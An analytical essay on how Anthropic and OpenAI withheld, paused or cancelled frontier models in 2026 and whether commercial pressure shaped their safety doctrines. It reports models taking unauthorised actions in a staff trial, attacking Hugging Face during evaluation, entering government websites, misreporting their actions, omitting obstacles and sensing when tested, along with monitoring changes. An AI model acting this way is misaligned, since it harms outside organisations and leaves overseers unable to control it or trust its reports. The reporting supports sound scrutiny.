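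The delay gave useful time to organisations like Mozilla, which had the staff to use it. There is much less evidence that it helped volunteer maintainers or organisations that are slow to install updates.

### Compared with GPT-2

| | GPT-2 in 2019 | Mythos Preview in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Mostly feared | Measured in real software and by a government tester |
| Early access to the strongest version | A few research groups | About 50 organisations at first, then about 200 |
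| Time until others had a comparable model | About three months | About three weeks |
| Charges of hype | Researchers who thought it was nothing special | A security researcher and a rival's chief executive |

Anthropic had a much stronger case for caution than OpenAI did in 2019. It could point to particular flaws that the affected software's developers could confirm. Waiting also had a clearer purpose, because Glasswing partners could fix flaws before attackers used them. GPT-2's research partners studied the model, but they couldn't make people less vulnerable to propaganda before its release.

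How quickly a rival caught up is more surprising, because the students who copied GPT-2 could not have come close to affording a model like Mythos Preview. But the cost of training keeps out only newcomers. OpenAI had the money and was already close behind, so it did not need to copy Anthropic's model.

Anthropic also had more to gain from publicity than OpenAI, which had no language model on sale when it announced GPT-2. Anthropic raised money in May at a $965 billion valuation and then filed to go public, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. This financial interest is a reason to check its claims about the model carefully, and the main ones have held up.

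### Did others follow?

Anthropic wrote in June that Project Glasswing had "taught us a great deal" about how to respond when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The most specific lesson is that AI can now find flaws faster than people can verify and fix them. This lesson does well on the outcome test, because Anthropic would have had no reason to draw it if maintainers had kept up. In response, the company shifted its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

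Anthropic also concluded from the export controls that, because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, a government could treat a minor one as an emergency. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

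None of this is good evidence of a race to the top. OpenAI criticised Anthropic's narrow programme and kept its own tiered one. On 6 October, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's design by adopting three tiers of access for security teams and placing its Glasswing partners in one of them. But it had been planning some kind of verification programme since April, so it may not have copied OpenAI. Both companies wanted to sell a powerful tool to defenders while keeping it from attackers, and tiers are a fairly obvious way to do that.

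Anthropic had more influence on the government. The Center for American Progress traces the June executive order to the announcement of Mythos, and the race to the top is supposed to end with governments requiring every company to take precautions. But the first company the government restrained was Anthropic, which had held its model back. The restriction came three days after Anthropic released a version with safeguards that, by its account, government testers later agreed were extraordinarily strong. Once officials restricted GPT-5.6 too, both companies faced similar consequences for releasing a frontier model, as they would under the kind of law the theory depends on. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in August but declined to publish it, so customers and investors can't read the standard and reward companies for meeting it.

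## OpenAI's paused and cancelled models of 2026

On 20 July 2026, three months after Altman dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview as marketing, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn a model from its own staff. By the end of November it had also slowed work on another model, interrupted training twice and cancelled a model it had planned to release in October.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What followed |
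|---|---|---|
| Announced 20 July | Staff access to a model that works alone for long periods | OpenAI had already restored limited access |
| Announced 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | GPT-6 Astra came out in early September |
| Announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Part of the work resumed, but the largest run stayed on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed without live internet access |
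| Announced 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

Most of OpenAI's pauses and cancellations in 2026 stopped work inside the company, whereas the developers of GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos Preview kept using those models while withholding them from the public. In 2026 OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions during testing and staff use. Some of these actions affected other organisations, so withholding a model from the public was no longer enough to protect outsiders from it.

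### A model taken away from staff

The model in the July announcement could work on a problem for very long periods without help. In May, OpenAI had announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI then let some employees use the model under monitoring, and it took actions that nobody had authorised. The company's tests had not caught this behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped when something blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

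OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole series of actions, because a series can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment." It argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause.

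This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But the trial was monitored and only employees had the model, so it was very different from a public launch. The episode supports starting with a small deployment and, if anything, counts against giving a model like this to everyone in order to learn from how they use it.

OpenAI had weaker evidence that its repairs worked. It replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. Since it had built the safeguards in response to such incidents, this was a fairly easy test. Several weeks of renewed use without a serious failure are more convincing, though OpenAI did not say how many people used the model or how much they used it.

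Even the staff trial had effects outside the company. One of the unauthorised actions made a research result public, and other people saw it and used it in their own work before OpenAI withdrew it.

### Slowing Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only "High". A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.

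OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview but had not slowed its development. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was also following a written rule.

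Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes it to the results for Astra and to an incident in July, when models OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 pointed out in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) that the two weeks must have begun around the time of the 7 August announcement. The August announcements therefore partly describe the same slowdown, and counting them as separate sacrifices would be a mistake.

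The new monitoring may have slowed OpenAI more than the pause did. 财联社 reported the company's estimate that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored models used, though this varied a lot between tasks. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored everything, it could do only 83% as much work as before (1 divided by 1.2) for as long as the monitoring lasted.

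刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, about four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI rates it Critical, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December that its own tests supported the rating. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because the model reached that threshold, but still sold it.

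Some online commenters quoted by 刘 called the pause marketing. Others asked how outsiders could tell a safety pause from a training run that had gone badly. The question is fair, because either would cause the same delay. A bad run doesn't fit Astra well, since the model came out a month later and was extremely capable, but nobody outside OpenAI can check why its largest run was on hold.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

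On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI mainly checked its models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and it had found in tests that this was becoming less reliable. Pachocki said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

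Two weeks later OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The pause lasted 11 days. In November, OpenAI described the changes it had made in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

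On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model reported its actions less honestly than OpenAI would accept. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Jain said the model had become more persistent, the same trait that had caused trouble in the staff trial.

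These faults are worse in combination, because a user can often undo an unauthorised action if the model reports it. If a model oversteps in 2% of tasks and admits it nine times out of ten, users will miss 2 cases in every 1,000 tasks. If it oversteps in 4% and admits it seven times out of ten, they will miss 12.

This decision meets the constraint test better than any other OpenAI has made since GPT-2. The company had a model, a planned launch and a commercial reason to go ahead, and there is no sign that the government told it to stop. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. But GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so OpenAI was giving up an improvement rather than its main product. It also had something to gain from looking careful, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

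Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but not the way OpenAI had reached it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University wanted governments to set enforceable rules, and thought the more AI companies talked about slowing down, the less changed. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that the matter was debated at all, and compared it to asking whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

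Carmakers have to meet published standards for brakes, but OpenAI did not say what result would have been good enough for GPT-6.1 Astra. Baronchelli noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Barez raised a more technical worry that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, don't settle this. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work and did about as well on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Added instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions. The model's system card, which Mowshowitz quoted, also reported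 more signs that it could tell when it was being tested. If it could, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra mainly with the model already on sale. As with GPT-2, this natural comparison can allow a series of acceptable steps to lead to an unacceptable model.

### What would the doctrine rule out?

凤凰网 reported that on 18 November, at the conference where he defended iterative deployment, Altman described the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had entered other organisations' systems as lessons. OpenAI did learn from them, but the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was evaluating models, before it had deployed them to anyone. Counting the attack as a success for iterative deployment stretches the term to cover any contact between a model and the world, including accidents.

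By then OpenAI had used iterative deployment to explain both releasing models and suspending one, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the doctrine. After a trial in July exposed serious faults, OpenAI concluded that iterative deployment was valuable. If the trial had gone smoothly, OpenAI would presumably have given more people access, which is also iterative deployment. The general conclusion therefore fails the outcome test. OpenAI also drew a narrower lesson, that tests designed for short tasks miss faults that appear in long ones. This lesson passes because OpenAI would have had no reason to draw it from a trouble-free trial.

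OpenAI can reply that iterative deployment always included staged access, as Brundage had argued about GPT-2. The release of DALL·E 2 supports this, as does the 2025 statement, which allowed for restricted release. On this reading, the pauses of 2026 were iterative deployment working as intended. But if iterative deployment means small steps with the option to stop, GPT-2 was an early example of it, and OpenAI can't also cite GPT-2 as a kind of caution it has outgrown.

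Iterative deployment means releasing models in small steps, which should rule out giving a new model to everyone at once. But OpenAI planned to do that with GPT-5.6 in June, until the government intervened. OpenAI could count its own staff and testers as the first step, but by that standard almost any software launch would qualify as iterative deployment.

Iterative deployment should also stop a developer from widening access while serious faults remain. It did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI decides which faults are serious. On the day it cancelled the model, OpenAI proposed a firmer limit in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear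 power. OpenAI called that standard aspirational and was still working on a framework. Unlike iterative deployment in its original form, a binding version would restrict training as well as release.

According to a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, which Parekh (2026) summarised in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their most capable models could be safely released. Some people were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and others whether to train them at all. In June, OpenAI had argued in *Built for broad benefit* that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". A company that kept its best models for itself would have the benefits, while outsiders could not find faults or adapt. Iterative deployment gives a strong reason not to do this for long, but much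 less guidance on how to handle a model that is too dangerous to release but too useful to delete.

Pachocki's essay also complicates OpenAI's 2025 argument, which relied on continuous progress. He expected the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" compared with those since 2023, and described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He wasn't predicting a single sudden leap, but the case for learning by release weakens as the jumps get bigger.

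### The proposal for shared limits

OpenAI responded by asking its rivals to accept limits too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as a common metric. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that keeping people in control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

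They proposed that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that developers should have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they argued that shared rules were needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. They cited OpenAI's September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost".

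This is close to the reasoning Anthropic gave in February when it dropped its promise to pause. Both companies were worried about being the only one to show restraint, which has a payoff of 0 in the table. This reasoning is also a change for OpenAI, whose original case for iterative deployment did not depend on competitors.

OpenAI, however, saw a need for shared rules before its pauses in 2026. It wrote in 2023 that coordinating a slowdown would probably be important, and Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) reported that the company recommended shared standards for frontier developers in 2025. Given this timing, the experience of 2026 can at most have confirmed what OpenAI already thought, though it may have made the need more urgent.

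The measure has problems because a small change in the score can go with a huge change in ability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training, and reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1. GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next piece of text was roughly equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the later models' uncertainty to choosing among 2.1. It would therefore matter a great deal exactly where the limit was and how each company measured the loss.

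Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures but pointed out that each company tests on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. A company with more repetitive code, for example, would get a lower loss from the same model. He also showed that perplexity doesn't measure the effects of later training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. If companies capped only the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path".

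OpenAI had partly allowed for this. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wanted to use perplexity alongside other tests and to base the first limit on whether people could still monitor the model. But Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. It is odd that OpenAI's proposal left them out, since its leaders had supported outside auditors in September and the company said in November that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research.

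In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on the idea, since a rule requiring proof of safeguards before each step could stop a company for years, but it is a fair criticism of the published proposal, which no company could yet break.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They said every leading developer should be willing to make this commitment, which seems to apply whatever rivals do. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still had its 2025 clause on rivals' releases, and OpenAI has not explained whether the commitment or the clause would take precedence if a careless competitor were about to build superintelligence first.

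### Did rivals gain from the pauses?

OpenAI has not published an estimate of how far its September pause set it back against competitors. If a model's abilities double every four months, a rival that kept working through those 11 days would have gained about 6% on OpenAI. That is a small gain, although restarting a large training run can take longer than stopping it. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using Astra. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training if it can use some of the idle machines to serve customers.

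Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, since customers who wanted something better than GPT-6 Astra in October had to wait for GPT-6.2 or switch to a competitor. Nobody has shown how many switched. OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat that autumn, but investors were already complaining in August about its growth.

Altman had tried to avoid pausing alone. At a staff meeting in September, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui, but no joint pause followed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic the week of that meeting and said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

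Anthropic later slowed down on its own. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that on 30 November, hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, although Amodei had previously called for 60.

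Amodei did not present the delay as a response to OpenAI, and it came two months after OpenAI's September pause, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic did during that pause. But a company trying to exploit its rival's caution would have had good reason to start training in November as planned.

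## Commercial pressure as a rival explanation

Given the money involved, critics doubt that either company learned its doctrine from holding a model back. They suspect that both would have moved towards release and competition anyway and found the lesson afterwards. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its shares began trading. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. The figure later fell towards $1 trillion. OpenAI was preparing to list its own shares in 2027.

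OpenAI came to see its caution over GPT-2 as excessive, while Amodei still thinks Anthropic was right to hold Claude back. Yet both companies now sell frontier models, as does Google, which held LaMDA back mainly to protect its reputation and business. Since the three companies reasoned so differently and all ended up selling frontier models, their reasoning may have had little to do with that outcome.

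Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo in 2024 that the voluntary safety policies of Anthropic and its rivals "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive." The psychologist Gary Marcus told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 defence of iterative deployment felt like marketing and was "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without proper testing.

### Money and doctrine since 2019

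| Date | OpenAI's money | OpenAI's models and doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Creates a for-profit arm in March; Microsoft invests $1 billion in July | Releases GPT-2 in stages, February to November |
| June 2020 | Starts selling access to GPT-3 | Argues that hosted access makes misuse easier to stop |
| Early 2023 | Microsoft promises billions more in January | Makes its long-term case for gradual release in February |
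| Spring 2025 | Raises $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation | Treats GPT-2 as a kind of caution it has outgrown; adds its clause on rivals' releases |
| August and September 2026 | Tells staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner; seeks $30 billion | Pauses training and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By 1 December 2026 | Lowers its target to $20 billion at most | Proposes shared limits on AI |

OpenAI announced its for-profit arm 25 days after GPT-2, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. When Microsoft invested that July, OpenAI said building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would mean "changing our focus", so it would license technology instead. Eleven months later it launched a product, the GPT-3 API, and the first reason it gave was to pay for its work.

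The timing counts against OpenAI. The company was selling a model by June 2020 but did not publish its detailed argument that deployment teaches lessons about safety until March 2022. It had released GPT-2 in stages before it sold a model, but it can't have decided to start selling because of lessons it learned by selling.

| Date | Anthropic's money | Anthropic's models and doctrine |
|---|---|---|
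| 2022 | Raises $580 million in April, mostly from the cryptocurrency firm FTX, which collapses in November | Holds Claude back from the summer |
| February and March 2023 | News breaks of a Google investment of about $300 million | Publishes its core views and opens Claude to customers |
| September 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion | Publishes the first RSP |
| February 2026 | Raises $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation | Publishes RSP version 3.0 |
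| May and June 2026 | Raises $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation; files draft listing documents | Keeps Mythos Preview from the public, then releases Fable 5 |
| October and November 2026 | Publishes its listing documents and goes public | Delays training of its next model |

A few months before it held Claude back, Anthropic raised more money than it had ever had. It already had FTX's $500 million when FTX collapsed, but it had lost its richest backer and needed others. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had bought a stake of about 10%, and Claude went on sale the next month. A cynic would say that Anthropic waited only while it had the money to. Anthropic's own explanation is that there was less reason to wait once the public had ChatGPT. Both explanations fit the same release date, so we can't use the timing to choose between them.

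The timing in February 2026 looks worse. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise 12 days after announcing a funding round that valued it at almost 100 times as much. But it had also made the promise six days before announcing Amazon's investment. Since Anthropic both adopted and dropped the promise around the time of a large investment, the timing alone seems to be weak evidence that investment led it to abandon the promise.

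Such coincidences are also common at a company that raises money so often. Anthropic had a funding round, a filing or a listing in at least five of the first 11 months of 2026, so a policy change in a month picked at random had at least a 45% chance of coinciding with one. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the new policy for about a year.

Stronger models may have caused both events, since they attract investors and also strain a safety policy written for weaker models. To show that money changed the doctrine, a critic would need more direct evidence, such as an investor's demand or an internal memo, and nobody has published any.

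### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its listing documents on 26 October 2026, almost five months after filing a confidential draft. They contain 69,800 words on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so the disclosure is less impressive than it sounds. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic, and wanted the company to publish a second document on the harm to everyone else.

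According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that these models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic also warned that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

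In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. As he read it, the core business plan was to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. He also concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model, which was slightly more than he expected.

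Public shareholders will have little power to push Anthropic into a release, because the founders can largely run the company through a special share. Its contracts for computing power may put more pressure on it. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, which would pay for a short pause. But Mills reported computing commitments of $750 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Breaking a voluntary promise to pause would embarrass Anthropic, but if it stopped selling for long enough to miss these payments, it could default on its debts.

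Anthropic has been open that competition shapes its policy. Semafor reported that when the company rewrote the RSP, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The disagreement with critics is over whether competition justifies Anthropic's conclusion or only explains why the company reached it.

### Motivated reasoning

People can reach a convenient conclusion without lying. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed experiments on how wishes affect beliefs. She distinguished between wanting an accurate conclusion and wanting a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion search their memories for supporting facts and choose rules of inference that favour it. They can believe it only if they can build a case that could persuade a neutral observer, and because they have built one, they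 feel objective.

In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine seriously endangered women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee, and so had more to lose by accepting the claim, found the article less convincing than women who drank little. The heavy drinkers weren't simply better informed about caffeine, since men's coffee drinking made no such difference.

A later experiment is closer to the situation of an AI company. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and had them negotiate a settlement. When the students knew their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they found out only afterwards. Knowing their side first had changed how they read the evidence.

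When executives at OpenAI and Anthropic read a safety test, they always know that a bad result would delay a product. Karnofsky noticed this commercial pressure under the old RSP. Thresholds set in advance and outside judges would reduce it, but neither company made much use of them when it held a model back.

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes Anthropic similarly, but without the psychology. It argues that Anthropic's safety reasons work so well because, "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications", and calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that they also suit the business. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, but Stratechery suspected it eventually would, because such data is very valuable for improving models. This analysis fits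 Anthropic's behaviour, but it is hard to refute, because if Anthropic had deleted the data, one could say it was courting customers who care about privacy.

A self-serving motive makes a company's endorsement of an argument less informative, but it doesn't make the argument false. OpenAI benefits from the claim that real use exposes problems that tests miss, and the claim is true, as the medical spam written with GPT-3 showed. Suppose a company would defend staying at the frontier 95% of the time if this were the right policy, and 85% of the time if it were wrong. Someone who started at 50% confidence in the policy should rise only to 53% on hearing the company defend it. If a neutral expert would defend the policy 80% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, hearing the expert defend it should raise that person from 50% to 80%. So when a company's conclusion suits its business,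 outsiders should judge the argument itself and give little weight to the company's endorsement.

In October 2026, Amodei told a critic on X that the race to the top is "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier", a lesson he said he had learned repeatedly. The RSP doesn't fit that lesson well. Anthropic published it when its best public model, Claude 2, was weaker than GPT-4, and OpenAI had a similar framework three months later. Amodei could reply that Claude 2 was close enough to the frontier to count, or that Mythos Preview later had far more influence on the government. But Anthropic told investors that its success depends on having the best model, and the lesson doesn't require that if being close is enough.

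### Decisions that cost money

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his exchange with Amodei. The list included a team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, the loss of the pause commitment and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei considered the chips and computing deals ordinary business. He defended the new RSP as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the comment better.

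He then gave his own list of decisions from the past year that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money. It included holding back Mythos Preview, applying strict filters against biological weapons, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and supporting California's SB 53 when backing AI regulation was politically risky. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial and did not think any of the decisions was a scheme, but he thought other considerations had left Anthropic with little choice in several cases.

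Lansing was less impressed by the support for SB 53, because Anthropic had opposed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That is a little unfair, since Anthropic said after SB 1047 was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Anthropic had asked for many of the amendments, and they weakened the bill.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence against the charge than any of its delayed launches. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. Anthropic warns in its listing documents that customers may delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company interested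 only in money would probably have signed the contract. The refusal came in the same month as the $30 billion round and the weaker RSP, so commercial pressure can't explain everything Anthropic did even then.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, also rejects the accusation of hypocrisy, because Anthropic had paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions that spring. It asks a narrower question: who will have the authority to slow Anthropic's next model once the company is public? The Pentagon dispute doesn't answer this, because Anthropic can refuse a customer and still build the next model on schedule. The accusation is mainly about whether it would ever stop building.

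OpenAI's best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled in the same month that it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. A company that cared only about the fundraising would have had an obvious reason to launch the model. OpenAI later lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Nobody has shown that the cancellation put investors off. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, had already reported in August that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue.

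OpenAI's earlier record is weaker. It promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI never kept the promise. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left that year and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Keeping the promise would have left less computing power for products, so it was a more direct test of OpenAI's priorities than a delayed launch would have been.

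### How much did withholding cost?

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much money a company loses by holding a model back. Releasing GPT-2 in stages cost OpenAI almost no revenue. The usual figure for delaying Claude in 2022, "billions", comes from Perrigo, who did not explain how he got it. Amodei has called the delay very expensive without giving a number.

OpenAI's valuation provides a rough check on Perrigo's estimate. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that OpenAI was discussing a share sale at about $29 billion, up from $14 billion in 2021. If ChatGPT caused the whole increase, having the first hit chatbot was worth about $15 billion to OpenAI's shareholders at that point. If Claude had a one in three chance of the same success, Anthropic gave up about $5 billion in expected value. Perrigo's estimate is therefore plausible in hindsight, but only if Claude had a good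 chance of similar success.

Anthropic lost its chance to lead in consumer chatbots, as Amodei says, but the loss was not permanent for investors. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Business customers turned out to be very lucrative, and in November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that most of his company's revenue came from them too, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

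There is no published estimate for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's sales give some idea of the scale. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation of public reports, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% from the second, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. So revenue more than doubled in the quarter when Anthropic was keeping its best model from the public. It might have grown faster with Mythos Preview on general sale. But Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need, and a company short of computing power gains less from selling another expensive model.

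OpenAI has not published an estimate of what it gave up in its September pause either. Both companies have the data to make such estimates, and publishing them would make their sacrifices easier to believe.

### Caution as marketing

Restraint can also attract customers, recruits and friendly politicians. Altman accused Anthropic of seeking these benefits with Mythos Preview, as academics had accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. Lansing argues that being "loudly self-aware of safety risks" is good public relations for Anthropic, because a suspicious public will then trust it more. Anthropic got some of this benefit from the Pentagon dispute, and CNBC reported that within days Claude had become the top free app in Apple's American store.

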